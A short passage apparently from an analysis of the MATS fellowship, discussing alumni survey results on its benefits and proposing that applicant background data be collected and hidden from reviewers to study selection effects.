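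MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that the 123 alumni who answered a voluntary survey most often named connections and a stronger CV, rather than new skills, as benefits of the fellowship. Alumni who answer such surveys tend to be the successful ones. Still, the answers resemble the results of the American summer programmes that Cohodes and colleagues studied, which changed where students applied more than what they knew.

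MATS could estimate the olympiad share directly by asking applicants which contests and camps they took part in, which scholarships they received, where they went to school and whether their parents have degrees. It should ask everyone at the first stage, so that the data include people who are later rejected, and hide the answers from reviewers, so that they don't become another credential. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a survey of alignment researchers that covers demographics and personality, and a public tool for filtering the answers. A similar survey could be used to ask the same questions of people who entered the field without a fellowship.
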